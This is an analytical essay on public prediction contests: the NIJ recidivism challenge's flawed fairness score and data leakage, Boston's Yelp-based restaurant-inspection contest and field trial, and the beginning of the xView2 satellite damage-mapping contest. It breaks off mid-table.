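The last row is the strongest evidence against the formula. A forecaster who knows nothing about any individual and gives everyone the base rate has a Brier score of 0.298 × 0.702, or 0.209. With no gap, the fairness score is 1 − 0.209, or 0.791. That is higher than the score of the logistic regression, which used age, criminal record and other facts to tell people apart.

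### What the winning teams did

Mohler and Porter pooled men and women and used only some of the variables, so their experiment did not settle what would happen in the contest. The contest results are nonetheless consistent with their findings.

Carroll, Carson and colleagues (2021), writing for the software company SAS, concluded in *Accounting for Racial Bias in Recidivism Forecasting, Year 3 Male Parolees Report* that no gain in accuracy could make up for a rise in false positives. They capped every forecast at 0.4999 and won first prize for fairness among men in the third year. The National Institute of Justice's results page lists their fairness score as 0.851, which is just 1 minus their Brier score of 0.149.

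Two teams had made more accurate forecasts than SAS for the same men. IdleSpeculation had a Brier score of 0.1463 and TrueFit had 0.1472, so with no gap they would have scored 0.8537 and 0.8528. Their actual scores were 0.8504 and 0.8502, which implies gaps of only about 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points. The gaps arose because both teams had forecast that some men would probably be arrested, and the resulting penalty put them behind SAS.

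Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler, the criminologist who later came second in NASA's algae contest, entered as MCHawks and won four fairness prizes. Circo and Wheeler (2022), in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, report that they also kept all their forecasts below 0.5. They had tried training models to balance the false positive rates directly, but on new data this did no better than the cap. In their later article, *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, they call their own solution trivial. The cap reduced their accuracy only slightly. The team also won an overall accuracy prize in the second round with the same capped forecasts, which Wheeler (2021), in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, attributes to luck.

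Porter and Mohler's team, PASDA, capped its forecasts for women in all three rounds and came first, third and second. It did not cap its forecasts for men in the first two rounds and won no fairness prize for them. The gaps were only 0.7 and 0.5 points, but without them the same forecasts would have placed near second both times. In the third round PASDA capped the men's forecasts too and still narrowly missed the top five. Capping did not guarantee a prize, because every team that did it had a gap of zero and was ranked against the others on accuracy alone.

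Of the 30 fairness prizes, 15 went to entries with no penalty, including all five for women in the third year. White and colleagues write in the conclusion of their 2022 report that most winners had penalties, but their table shows that exactly half did. Some of the 15 entries without a penalty may have had no gap by accident, since a model that rarely gives women a probability above 0.5 will sometimes flag none of them.

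Teams could also use the cap to avoid a penalty caused by chance. When a model flags only a few dozen people, a handful of unexpected outcomes can create a gap even if the model is even-handed. Circo and Wheeler's worked example exaggerates this effect because it divides the false positives by the number of people flagged, whereas the usual false positive rate divides them by the number with no new arrest. But they are right about the incentive. Among penalized entries, the average penalty in each category was between 0.012 and 0.025, roughly three to eight times the distance between first and fifth place, so a careful contestant would have capped the forecasts just to avoid the risk.

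A capped forecast still ranks nearly everyone from low to high risk, and a parole department could flag people above a threshold of its own, say 0.3. But then the false positive rates could differ between Black and white parolees, and the contest did not measure by how much. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own winning entry, whose lack of bias they call somewhat artificial.

### Information from the future

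The accuracy prizes had a different fault, a form of data leakage. The supervision records NIJ added in the second round contained clues about who would be arrested.

Carroll and colleagues noticed that certain combinations of two employment variables, jobs held per year and the share of days employed, occurred only among people with no new arrest. If the share of days employed was more than three times the number of jobs per year, the person had no new arrest in the three years.

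They could not fully explain the rule, but they suspected that some records ran for much longer than the contest's three years. The arithmetic supports this, because the rule can be true only if the record is longer than three years. Someone who kept a single job throughout a four-year record has 0.25 jobs per year and was employed on 100% of days. Three times 0.25 is 0.75, which is less than 1, so the rule applies. With a two-year record, the same person would have 0.5 jobs per year. Three times 0.5 is 1.5, so the rule would not apply. If records tended to stop when police arrested someone, a long record would mean no arrest.

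Such clues revealed the outcome for 1,726 people, 18.4% of those in the third-round training data. When the SAS team measured how much each type of information contributed to its best model's forecasts, the leaked information accounted for 72%, criminal history for 7% and age for 6%.

Other teams also found clues. Porter and Mohler saw that nobody with a blank in either employment variable had a new arrest, so they set the forecast to zero for the 274 such people in the test data. Jegede and colleagues report that TrueFit suspected the extra decimal places in some variables hinted at when an arrest had happened. IdleSpeculation tried to recover the original numbers, including the length of the record, from the averages.

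TrueFit and IdleSpeculation also scored well ahead of the other teams once NIJ released these variables. In the first year, the three best Brier scores for men were 0.1900, 0.1907 and 0.1910. In the second, they were 0.1542 (TrueFit), 0.1552 (IdleSpeculation) and 0.1619. The two teams may simply have been better, but it seems at least as likely that the leak helped them.

NIJ had tried to avoid this kind of problem by withholding the supervision variables from the first round, since a parole officer would not have them on the day of release. But White and colleagues describe the variables as averages over three years of supervision, and NIJ did not recalculate them for each round. Contestants forecasting the second year were therefore using information from the third. Recording each person's situation at the start of each year would have solved this, and is the first fix the SAS team recommends.

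The SAS team advised against using any of the contest's models in practice. For the second and third years this seems right. It may be too sweeping for the first-year forecasts, which were made before contestants had the leaked variables for the people in the test. Those models were not very impressive, however. For men, the best of them had a Brier score of 0.1900, about 10% lower than NIJ got by giving each person the average rate for their age, race and sex (0.2100). (The 2022 report's first-year figures for women look like a mislabelling. It gives 0.1719 as the best score, which on the results page is the average for men and women. The best score for women was 0.1538.)

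### What an arrest measures

Even without the leak, the models would have been predicting arrests, whereas a parole department presumably cares about crimes. Arrest is a proxy outcome, an easily measured stand-in for what the sponsor wants to know.

At the webinar, Eric Martin, a social science analyst at NIJ, acknowledged that researchers disagree about how to measure reoffending. He said NIJ chose arrests for new crimes because practitioners are trying to prevent them and because the data were reliable and accessible. NIJ left out arrests for breaking parole rules, such as missing an appointment. That was a good decision, because those arrests depend even more on how strictly an officer supervises someone.

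Jegede and colleagues object that an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime, and that arrests are a better guide to how police work than to how much crime there is. Police decide where to patrol and whom to stop, so two people who behave the same way can have different chances of arrest if police watch one more closely. Black people make up about a third of Georgia's population but 64% of arrests, though these figures alone can't show how much of the difference comes from policing. The contest also treated all arrests equally, so an arrest for trespassing counted the same as one for assault.

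A webinar participant asked how contestants should deal with biased arrests. Joel Hunt, an NIJ computer scientist, replied that the bias should be equally present in the training and test data, so contestants could account for it in their models. But the scoring rewarded reproducing the bias, not correcting it. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a model that predicts the extra arrests will have a better Brier score than one that corrects for them. And if the training and test data share the same bias, no one can detect it from the scores.

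The ACLU authors also criticise two of the inputs, the risk score and supervision level that Georgia had already given each parolee. Documents they obtained through a public records request show that both came from a tool designed to predict arrest. Parolees on a higher level see their parole officers more often, so officers have more chances to discover an offence. A model could learn that close supervision goes with arrest, recommend close supervision for similar people, and then appear to be right when more of them are arrested.

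This feedback loop is plausible, but the supervision level itself probably did not matter much in the contest. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) tallied the five variables that each of 23 winning teams reported as most important. Only one team listed the supervision level, while about a quarter listed the risk score, which was most common in the first-year models (40%). The loop would also operate only if a department used a model to set supervision levels.

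### Who made the choices

Staff at the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) designed the contest with colleagues from two other Justice Department bureaus, the Georgia parole department, and Tammy Meredith, a contracted expert who helped prepare the data. NIJ's summary article describes the collaboration but does not identify who proposed each rule. At the webinar, Hunt said penalizing false negatives would have been just as correct, but the team had decided false positives mattered more. He also said NIJ had chosen metrics clear enough to judge an open contest and was not endorsing them as the right ones.

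Nobody seems to have explained why the threshold was set at 0.5. It is a natural default, because above it an arrest is more likely than not, but parole departments have no particular reason to act at that point. Circo and Wheeler found that at 0.5 their second-year model missed nearly 84% of the people who were later arrested. At 0.35 it missed 66% and wrongly flagged 13% of those who were not. A department with plenty of places on a job programme might prefer the lower threshold, while one choosing people for intensive supervision might want a higher one.

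NIJ took much more care over privacy than over the scoring formula. A team of five spent about six months making the records hard to trace to individuals, had an outside data archive check the work, and then took it to an ethics board. A similar review of the formula would probably have caught the flaw quickly. In the 2022 report, NIJ's staff note that their simple demographic models had no fairness penalty because none of the forecasts reached 0.5. They give this as a reason for leaving those models out of the fairness comparison, but the winners used the same loophole.

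Jegede and colleagues found no indication that NIJ had consulted the people in the data, told them about the contest or given them a way to object. They would also have involved public defenders and people who help parolees with their cases. They thought proper consultation might have led NIJ to redesign or drop the contest. People who had been through parole in Georgia could have told NIJ what leads to an arrest and how being labelled high-risk affects someone's life. Either would have helped NIJ choose the outcome and the threshold, though a parolee would not necessarily have spotted a flaw in the fairness formula. Jegede and colleagues work for organisations that are deeply sceptical of risk scores, but the SAS team, which has no objection to forecasting as such, also recommended working with organisations that represent formerly incarcerated people.

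The critique is less persuasive in its objection to contestants who knew little about criminal justice. One winning team described itself as engineers unfamiliar with the research, and another said it had spent most of its time on a general software library; each won $6,000. Attracting outsiders is one of the main reasons to hold a prize contest, and if a sponsor has chosen the right outcome and score, it shouldn't matter much whether the winner has read the literature. The contestants' ignorance mattered more here because the score left so much out.

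Contestants, including several winners, understood the problems well. The SAS paper and six of the other 25 winning papers questioned how reliable or useful the results were. NIJ had sensibly asked winners to suggest better metrics, but their papers were due in September 2021, after the prizes had been decided. The announced criteria were already fixed by the time of the webinar, a few days after the launch.

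### Repairing the score

The winners proposed two main repairs to the fairness score. Neither would have been enough by itself.

The first is to lower the threshold. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the base rate for each year (about 30%, 26% and 19%), so that a model flags anyone with an above-average risk. Many more people would then be above the threshold, which would make the measured gap much more meaningful. But a contestant could still give everyone a forecast just below the base rate. In Mohler and Porter's data, that would score about 0.791, while a model with a Brier score of 0.192 would score 0.808 × (1 − gap). The model would lose if its gap were larger than about 2 percentage points.

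Circo and Wheeler propose adding the penalty instead of multiplying by it:

Score = Brier score + λ × gap in false positive rates

Lower scores are better, and λ (lambda) sets how much fairness counts. They suggest setting it to 0.1, which would greatly reduce the penalty for a small, accidental gap. With the threshold still at 0.5, though, the capped linear regression, which flags nobody, would still beat the ordinary one, 0.192 to 0.1938.

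The two changes work much better together. With a threshold at the base rate and a λ of 0.1, giving everyone the same forecast would score 0.209, and a model with a Brier score of 0.192 would beat it unless its gap exceeded about 17 points. But fairness would then count for very little. A sponsor has to decide how much accuracy it would give up to close the gap, and NIJ's formula set this trade-off without anyone having to discuss it.

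Other suggestions would bring the test closer to actual use. Circo and Wheeler would set the threshold from the number of places a department has for intensive supervision, or from the costs and benefits of supervising each person. If the sponsor doesn't know these, it could average the scores at several thresholds. The SAS team would count false negatives as well as false positives and check several definitions of fairness. Mohler and Porter would show error rates across a range of thresholds and account for how serious each crime was.

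Circo and Wheeler also raise the possibility of judging fairness separately from accuracy. Another federal contest did roughly this in 2021–22, when the National Center for Education Statistics looked for software to mark pupils' written answers in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) reading test. It ranked entries by how closely their marks agreed with those of human scorers, and asked entrants to analyse in a technical report whether the software treated some groups of pupils differently. A team could not rise in the ranking by giving everyone the same mark, because that would agree badly with the human marks. But the human marks were the standard for both accuracy and fairness. If human scorers were too harsh on some pupils, software that copied them would look fair, just as a model that predicts biased arrests looks accurate.

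### What came of it

In its initial summary article, NIJ said that the winning forecasts were substantially better than chance and than simple demographic averages, and that the contest had demonstrated the value of open data and competition. It also noted that winners of the fairness prizes had smaller penalties than other entrants, and took this to suggest that models became fairer as they became more accurate. The smaller penalties don't support that conclusion, because the prizes went to entries with small penalties, and several winners had eliminated the penalty by flagging nobody.

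By January 2025 NIJ was more cautious. In their review that year, White and colleagues call the contest's definitions of fairness narrow and admit it was a mistake not to require winners to discuss fairness and bias in their papers. NIJ had tried to make up for this with a meeting of the winners in December 2021. White and colleagues also accept that "leakiness" may have inflated the importance of some variables. They do not discuss the cap, and they leave a closer look at the fairness score to a later publication.

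The review argues that there was no practical difference between the winning models, and that simple ones did about as well as complex ones. This is convincing for the first year, when the nine prize-winning Brier scores for men ranged only from 0.1900 to 0.1922. The review also recommends that parole departments prefer models that staff can understand and explain, which is probably the most useful advice to come out of the contest. Its suggestion that departments look for early measures of employability is less convincing. It is based on the second- and third-year models, and the employment variables were among the ones that leaked, though employment may well help people stay out of trouble.

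No agency appears to have adopted a winning model. NIJ's 2025 review doesn't name any that did, and it encourages departments to repeat the exercise with their own, more detailed data. The contest had blurred or removed details to protect people's privacy, so a department would have had to rebuild any winning model anyway. Wheeler (2022) thinks data scientists already working for state agencies could do this themselves (*New paper an open source replication of a winning recidivism prediction model*). He and Circo published their code to help.

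## Targeting restaurant inspections in Boston: from contest to field trial

Boston went further than the parole departments by trying out a prize-winning model. In 2016 the city gave its restaurant inspectors lists drawn up partly with the model, and economists recorded where the inspectors went and what they found. The model was much better than the inspectors at finding restaurants with violations, but so was a simple average of each restaurant's past violations. The inspectors also mostly went to the restaurants they had already planned to visit.

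### The contest and its score

Boston had 3,043 restaurants and 18 inspectors in 2015, according to *Crunching data for a cause*, an article from Harvard's engineering school. In April that year the review site Yelp launched a contest called Keeping It Fresh with the city, four Harvard economists and DrivenData, the company that later ran NASA's algae contest. Customers often mention dirt and bad food in their reviews, so Yelp hoped the city could use reviews to decide where to inspect first. Boston's inspectors already chose which restaurants to visit, and their managers expected them to put the riskiest first, although Yelp's announcement, *Data science contest keeping it fresh predict restaurant health scores* (2015), said that cities send inspectors out "in a mostly random fashion". Yelp paid the prizes ($3,000 for the winner and $1,000 each for two runners-up), and the city promised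 only to look into using the winning algorithm.

Contestants received the records of 34,879 inspections going back to 2006, along with Yelp's reviews, ratings and business details. For each inspection they had to predict how many violations the inspector would find at three levels of severity. Building defects are minor violations, for example, fruit flies are a major one and poor refrigeration is severe. The organisers combined the three counts into one total:

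Weighted violations = minor + (2 × major) + (5 × severe)

They then compared the predicted and actual totals:

Score = √( sum of [log(predicted total + 1) − log(actual total + 1)]² ÷ number of inspections )

*Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) sets out this metric, on which a lower score is better. The logarithms make it a measure of proportional error. If a model predicts 0 violations and the inspector finds 3, the error adds 1.92 to the sum. If it predicts 20 and the inspector finds 30, the error adds only 0.15. The metric therefore gives contestants more reason to separate spotless restaurants from nearly spotless ones than to separate bad restaurants from terrible ones, but an inspector with too little time cares mainly about restaurants with many violations. *Winning Kaggle* (2015), written by a blogger who finished a model after missing the deadline,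 points out that Boston didn't need exact counts, only to know which restaurants would have many violations, which a few and which none.

The results also depend on the weights, which are 1 for a minor violation, 2 for a major one and 5 for a severe one. Ten building defects count as much as two severe violations, and a menu without an allergen warning counts as much as a broken fridge. During the final test, inspectors found 1,593 minor violations, 153 major ones and 341 severe ones. Minor violations made up 44% of the 3,604 total points. Glaeser and colleagues advise cities to settle such trade-offs by talking to the people concerned, but they don't explain how the weights were chosen.

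### A test on inspections that had not happened yet

More than 700 people signed up, and 55 of them submitted 449 sets of predictions while the public leaderboard was open. The leaderboard scored the predictions against past inspections that the organisers had held back. The sample records in DrivenData's *From raw Yelp reviews to a model of hygiene violations* show that the training and test inspections came from the same years. This was a weakness because a contestant predicting an inspection from 2011 could use the results of one from 2012, possibly at the same restaurant, while a city planning next month's visits has no later results to use.

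The final ranking avoided this problem because it tested the algorithms prospectively, on inspections that hadn't happened yet. At the start of July, 23 contestants submitted 36 final algorithms. Over the next six weeks, the city inspected 364 restaurants as usual, and the organisers compared the predictions with what the inspectors found. The same approach would have been slow for re-arrests, which take up to three years to observe, but restaurant inspections produce results every day.

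DrivenData's *Announcing the results of our Keeping It Fresh competition* lists Liliana Medina, a data scientist working in England, in first place. Her entry averaged the predictions of two kinds of decision-tree model. Qingchen Wang, who was starting a doctorate in Amsterdam, came second with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both used each restaurant's inspection history as well as Yelp data. Wang had noticed that many restaurants don't clean up after a failed inspection, and treated repeat offenders as a special case.

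Glaeser and colleagues then estimated what the algorithms would be worth to the city. They took all the restaurants in the data, let each algorithm choose the 364 it ranked as the worst, and predicted how many weighted violations inspectors would have found there:

| Who chooses the 364 restaurants | Weighted violations | Compared with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors (actual result) | 3,604 | – |
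| Second-place algorithm (predicted) | 4,756 | +32% |
| First-place algorithm (predicted) | 5,406 | +50% |

This is the source of their claim that Boston could be 30% to 50% more productive. They also calculated that, with the winning algorithm, inspectors could have found the same 3,604 points in 219 visits, 40% fewer. Newspapers repeated that figure.

These figures compare real violations with predicted ones. The prospective test measured how well the algorithms predicted results only at restaurants that inspectors had chosen to visit, but the estimate depends on what they would have found at the restaurants they skipped. Choosing the 364 highest predictions from a large pool also tends to favour predictions that are too high, much as the top score in a contest tends to be a lucky one. Glaeser and colleagues knew that the estimate needed checking and were already running a field experiment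 when they published it.

Their estimate also did not compare the algorithms with a simple alternative, so it showed that the algorithms might beat the inspectors, but not whether the city needed a contest to do that.

### When a contest beats a consultant

Boston could have hired a consultancy instead. Glaeser and colleagues built a small economic model to work out which is the better choice.

In the model, an expert reliably produces decent work, while a cheaper worker reliably produces only basic work. Each also has the same probability, φ (phi), of a breakthrough that gives the best possible result. A consultancy's fee pays for one expert. If the city offers the same money as a prize, it attracts N cheaper workers, where N is the number of them that the fee could have paid for, and it uses the best entry. Writing V for the value of each result to the city, the contest is better if

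(1 − φ)^(1 − N) − 1 > (V of decent work − V of basic work) ÷ (V of best result − V of decent work)

The left side grows as breakthroughs become more likely or the number of entrants rises. The right side depends on how much the city loses by settling for basic work relative to what it gains from a breakthrough.

Suppose basic work is worth $20,000 to the city, decent work $60,000 and a breakthrough $100,000, and that five people will enter a contest for the price of one consultant. The contest is then the better choice if each person has more than about a 16% chance of a breakthrough. At 20%, the contest is worth $74,000 on average and the consultant $68,000. At 10%, the contest is worth $53,000 and the consultant $64,000. If 20 people would enter for the same money, a 4% chance would be enough. The city also has to be able to accept getting only basic work if nobody has a breakthrough.

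The model explains well why contests suit problems that many people are happy to work on for little money. Its labels fit Boston less well because the entrants weren't all low-skilled. The third-place finisher managed a team of data scientists, and several entrants were probably experts working for very little. The contest was also cheap because Yelp paid for it and the economists helped design it for free. Glaeser and colleagues warn that other cities may not find unpaid advisers so easily.

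The model leaves out two possibilities that turned out to matter: the city could do the work itself, and people might not act on an algorithm's predictions. The economists chose not to consider the first. They also assumed that a better algorithm would be worth more to the city, which is true only if people act on its predictions.

### The field trial

The trial ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. A late draft with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, contains the detailed figures and refers to Boston only as "the City".

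The city did not test the winning algorithm. In an earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) explain that it chose the second-place entry, which was Wang's, because its staff would find it substantially easier to run. The city's data scientists adapted the code and ran it again before the trial. (The 2019 draft credits this algorithm with a theoretical gain of about 40%, but in the original estimates that was the winner's figure and the runner-up's was 32%.)

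Every two weeks, the city combined three rankings of the restaurants in each inspector's area:

- **The inspector's own list.** Inspectors ranked restaurants in the order in which they intended to visit them.
- **The simple average.** The city ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections.
- **The Yelp model.** Wang's adapted random forest used past inspections together with Yelp's reviews, ratings and business details.

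Staff took equal numbers of restaurants from the top of each ranking, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into one list, which they asked inspectors to work through in order. They told inspectors that data had been used to help choose the extra restaurants, but did not mention algorithms, in case the word put people off.

The design was clever. The inspectors committed to their own choices first, which let the economists see what the inspectors would have done without help. Each list covered one area, so the same inspector usually judged restaurants from all three rankings, and a strict or lenient inspector would affect all three alike.

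The lists were far too long, however. They contained 1,042 restaurants in all, and inspectors visited 361. The main analysis covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20, of which inspectors visited 280:

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Average weighted violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
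| Simple average only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| Yelp model only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Restaurants chosen by either algorithm alone had about 5 more points than those chosen by inspectors alone, equivalent to roughly one additional severe violation each. The economists describe the gain as over 50%, though the figures in the table imply more than 70%. The 2019 draft used a slightly different sample and method and reported gains of 49% and 55%.

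The Yelp model beat the simple average by 0.15 points. The trial was too small to show that the two were equally good, because the margin of error runs from about 4 points in favour of the average to 4 points in favour of the model. But it provides no evidence that nine years of reviews and a prize-winning algorithm improved on an average that can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The economists had little reason to play down Yelp's data, since one had worked for the company and another had consulted for technology firms including Yelp.

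Reviews may still contain useful information. Farronato and Zervas (2018) found that reviews predict violations involving food temperature and pests better than those involving building upkeep. A total that gives so much weight to minor violations such as building defects may therefore have hidden some of the reviews' value. Yelp reviews might have performed better in a contest to predict only severe violations.

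The organisers could have run the simple comparison before anyone entered. DrivenData gave contestants a benchmark model, but it used only the words in reviews. If the benchmark had used each restaurant's own record instead, the leaderboard would have shown how much the more complex methods added. Boston's own staff could have achieved most of the value of the best result with basic work, so under the contest-or-consultant model the city would have had little reason to pay for either.

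### Why inspectors passed over the algorithms' choices

Inspectors were half as likely to visit a restaurant that only an algorithm had picked as one that only they had picked. Nearly all of them behaved this way, so a few stubborn inspectors can't explain the gap.

The lists still improved decisions somewhat, though Kim and colleagues are right that the gains did not "fully translate" into better ones. On the draft's figures, 78 of the 280 visits were to restaurants that no inspector had ranked in the top 20. Inspectors found an average of about 12.6 points at these, compared with about 7.9 at the other 202, and about 9.2 overall. If they had visited restaurants from every row of the table at the same rate, the average would have been about 10.3, or 12% more, assuming the restaurants they skipped were like those they visited.

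The rankings were not designed around an inspector's working day. When city staff later asked inspectors why they had not followed the lists, the most common answer was distance. Neither the contest's score nor the city's lists accounted for the distance between restaurants, although the department encouraged inspectors to group their visits. Inspectors also had to follow up complaints within a set time, return within 30 days to restaurants with serious violations, and visit places such as hospitals and nursing homes three times a year. They were supposed to see each ordinary restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. Inspectors who could finish a third of a list had to choose which restaurants to visit, and the lists' random order did little to help them plan a route.

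The case for the inspectors is therefore fairly strong on its face. They knew about travel, overdue visits and much else that the algorithms did not. But the economists checked whether the inspectors' choices had served those other purposes, and found little sign of it:

- **Distance.** Inspectors often passed over an algorithm's choice that was closer than the restaurant they went to next.
- **Overdue visits.** Restaurants that only inspectors had ranked highly had gone 181 days since their last inspection. The figure was 165 days for the simple average and 153 for the Yelp model, and these differences could be due to chance.
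- **Serious violations.** The algorithms' choices had slightly more violations at every level, including the most severe.
- **Popularity.** Inspectors did not clearly favour restaurants with more Yelp reviews, where a problem might affect more people.

The trial found no measured benefit from the overrides, but these checks could easily have missed a modest one. With dozens of restaurants on a list, an unvisited one will usually be near the inspector, so finding one nearby doesn't show that a whole day's route would have been shorter. A four-week gap in how long restaurants had waited could matter to a department that is behind schedule, even if the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance.

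A better defence of the inspectors is that they may have recognised which of the algorithms' choices were dirty, visited those, and skipped the ones they knew to be clean. That would make the algorithms look better than they were. The economists found that inspectors had not systematically chosen restaurants from higher up the algorithms' rankings, but nobody knows what they would have found in the restaurants they skipped. If the inspectors were right to override the algorithms on violations alone, though, the skipped restaurants must have averaged below about 7 points, while the visited ones averaged nearly 12. Local knowledge seems unlikely to explain such a big difference, especially as inspectors changed areas every two years.

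A more likely explanation is that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb, though the evidence for this is thin. People involved in the trial said inspectors expected more violations at chains, seafood restaurants, and older and cheaper places. Their choices leaned slightly that way. The restaurants that only inspectors picked had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 years for those picked only by the simple-average method and 1.7 years for those picked only by the Yelp model.

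Research on bail decisions also suggests that overriding an algorithm often makes decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some of Boston's inspectors may have been equally good, but with about 20 visits per inspector, the trial was too short to identify them.

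The inspectors probably missed violations they could have found with little extra effort, but that doesn't mean the city should have ordered them to follow the lists. In the 2019 draft, 54% of each algorithm's top-ranked restaurants served what the economists call ethnic cuisine, compared with 32% of the inspectors' choices. Some inspection departments are wary of such targeting, and the score did not account for fairness. Past violations also partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were. Restaurants with good records may become less careful if they learn that nobody will visit, and an eight-week test would not reveal this.

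The organisers could have designed the contest to account for several of these problems. For instance, they could have ranked entries by the violations found in a day's route of nearby restaurants, and limited each list to what an inspector could finish. To do that, they would have had to ask inspectors how they plan a day.

### What other cities do

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had run pilots that used data to set priorities, but all left inspectors considerable freedom to decide where to go. The late draft covers the first 29 departments, which serve 37 of the largest American cities. Seven used some kind of data-driven ranking. Two had tried richer data from outside sources, including Google and Twitter. Every department that had tried a more sophisticated method had gone back to a simpler one.

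Most departments that used no algorithm thought they lacked the data or the technical skill. But all 29 departments had their own inspection records, which are all the simple average requires, and 76% were behind on inspections. A contest that advertises the most advanced method may reinforce this mistaken belief, although the interviews don't show that it does.

Over 70% of the departments rated inspectors' discretion as important or very important. One manager gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier and may fall behind on hygiene as the season approaches. Inspectors know about this pattern, which an algorithm might miss. Two departments said the freedom to choose also helps prevent burnout. But discretion can also mean that staff hardly use a system. In one department, 39% of 36 inspectors had never used the system's recommendations, and only four people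 looked at them every week.

Accounts of what happened next in Boston differ. DrivenData's *Using Yelp reviews to flag restaurant health risks* states that by 2017 the city had used the top algorithms to find 25% more violations, and had found around 60% of the most critical ones sooner. The company gives no source for these figures. They don't differ wildly from the trial's results, but DrivenData sells contests and doesn't mention how this one ended. According to the economists' late draft, the city explored ways to target inspections for a few more years, then dropped the programme and returned to its old system, which considers only complaints and the number of inspections each restaurant is due.

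In 2015 Michael Luca, one of the economists, was confident that "a bunch of cities" would be using something like Yelp reviews to direct inspectors within three years, according to HeraldNet's *Yelp plans to highlight restaurants with poor safety ratings*. Interviews he later helped conduct suggest that hardly any cities do this.

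## Mapping disaster damage from satellite images: the xView2 contest

Boston's inspectors mostly passed over the restaurants that a prize-winning model had picked. Emergency agencies made more use of the models from xView2, a contest the US Defense Department launched in 2019 to map damaged buildings from satellite images. Within a year, agencies were using the winning models on wildfires and hurricanes, and a related model helped map damage from Turkey's February 2023 earthquakes. But the contest scored entries only on disasters that also appeared in the training data, and in later tests similar models did much worse on disasters they hadn't been trained on.

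Assessing damage on the ground is slow and dangerous. In California, crews have 24 to 48 hours to record which buildings a wildfire has damaged, sometimes while it is still burning, according to *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that looks for useful commercial technology, offered $150,000 in prizes for software that could assess damage from satellite images. Contestants received pairs of images of the same place before and after a disaster. Their software had to find every building and grade its damage on a four-level scale.

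### Agreeing on a damage scale

The agencies had no common way to grade damage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a scale mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes, and California's fire department, CAL FIRE, used a different one for burnt houses. Many analysts only marked buildings as damaged or undamaged because they had no time for finer grades.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, who prepared the contest data with DIU, therefore held a series of conference calls with FEMA, CAL FIRE, NASA, the US Geological Survey and the National Guard in California and Indiana. Together they settled on the Joint Damage Scale, which Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019), in *xBD*, set out:

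- **No damage:** no sign of water, burns or structural harm.
- **Minor damage:** visible cracks, missing parts of a roof, partial burning, or water or lava nearby.
- **Major damage:** a partly collapsed roof or wall, or water or mud all around the building.
- **Destroyed:** a building that has burnt down, collapsed, disappeared, or is at least partly under water or mud.

Consultation was better here than in the algae, parole or restaurant contests, because the future users helped define the task before anyone wrote the rules. The agencies on the calls were all American, but the researchers also worked with disaster experts from other parts of the world. The scale was still a compromise, because it had to cover every kind of disaster, suit a learning algorithm and rely only on what is visible in satellite images. Gupta and colleagues call it a first attempt, not an authoritative rating.

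Annotators outlined each building in the "before" image and graded its damage in the "after" image. Experts from FEMA, NASA and the California Air National Guard then checked random samples and found that 2–3% of the grades were wrong. But the experts were looking at the same kind of image as the annotators, so if an earthquake had crushed a building's ground floor and left its roof intact, the annotators, the experts and the contestants' software could all have called it undamaged.

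The resulting dataset, xBD, covers 19 disasters from 2011 to 2019, including hurricanes, floods, wildfires, tornadoes, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions and one earthquake, in Mexico City. It has 22,068 images, or 11,034 pairs, covering about 45,000 square kilometres. Gupta and colleagues report 850,736 building annotations, but this total seems to include each building twice, once per image, since their damage-level figures add up to exactly half that. Of those 425,368 buildings, 74% had no damage, 9% had minor damage, 7% had major damage and 7% were destroyed. The annotators could not classify the other 3%.

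### One weak grade drags down the score

Because most buildings were undamaged, software that graded every building as undamaged would be correct for about three-quarters of them. The organisers therefore used F1, a metric that combines precision and recall. For the "destroyed" grade, precision is the share of pixels graded as destroyed that really are, and recall is the share of truly destroyed pixels that the software finds.

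F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 pixels show destroyed buildings, and the software grades 80 pixels as destroyed, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67 out of a possible 1.

The contest calculated one F1 for finding buildings and one for each damage grade. Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024), in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*, describe how it combined them:

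Damage score = 4 ÷ (1/F1 for none + 1/F1 for minor + 1/F1 for major + 1/F1 for destroyed)

Overall score = 0.3 × F1 for finding buildings + 0.7 × damage score

The damage score is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four damage grades, so one low score pulls it down sharply. If the four scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, their average is 0.68 but their harmonic mean is 0.46. With an F1 of 0.85 for finding buildings, the overall score is 0.58. Raising the weakest grade from 0.2 to 0.4 would lift the overall score to 0.71, while raising the best grade from 0.9 to 1 would add less than 0.005.

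This closed the loophole that parole contestants had used by flagging nobody. Software that graded everything as undamaged would get an F1 of zero for each of the other three grades, and so a damage score of zero.

The winner was Victor Durnov, whose entry combined 12 neural networks. Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, give its scores on the hidden images used for the final ranking, along with those of the simple model that the organisers supplied as a benchmark:

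| | Finding buildings | None | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
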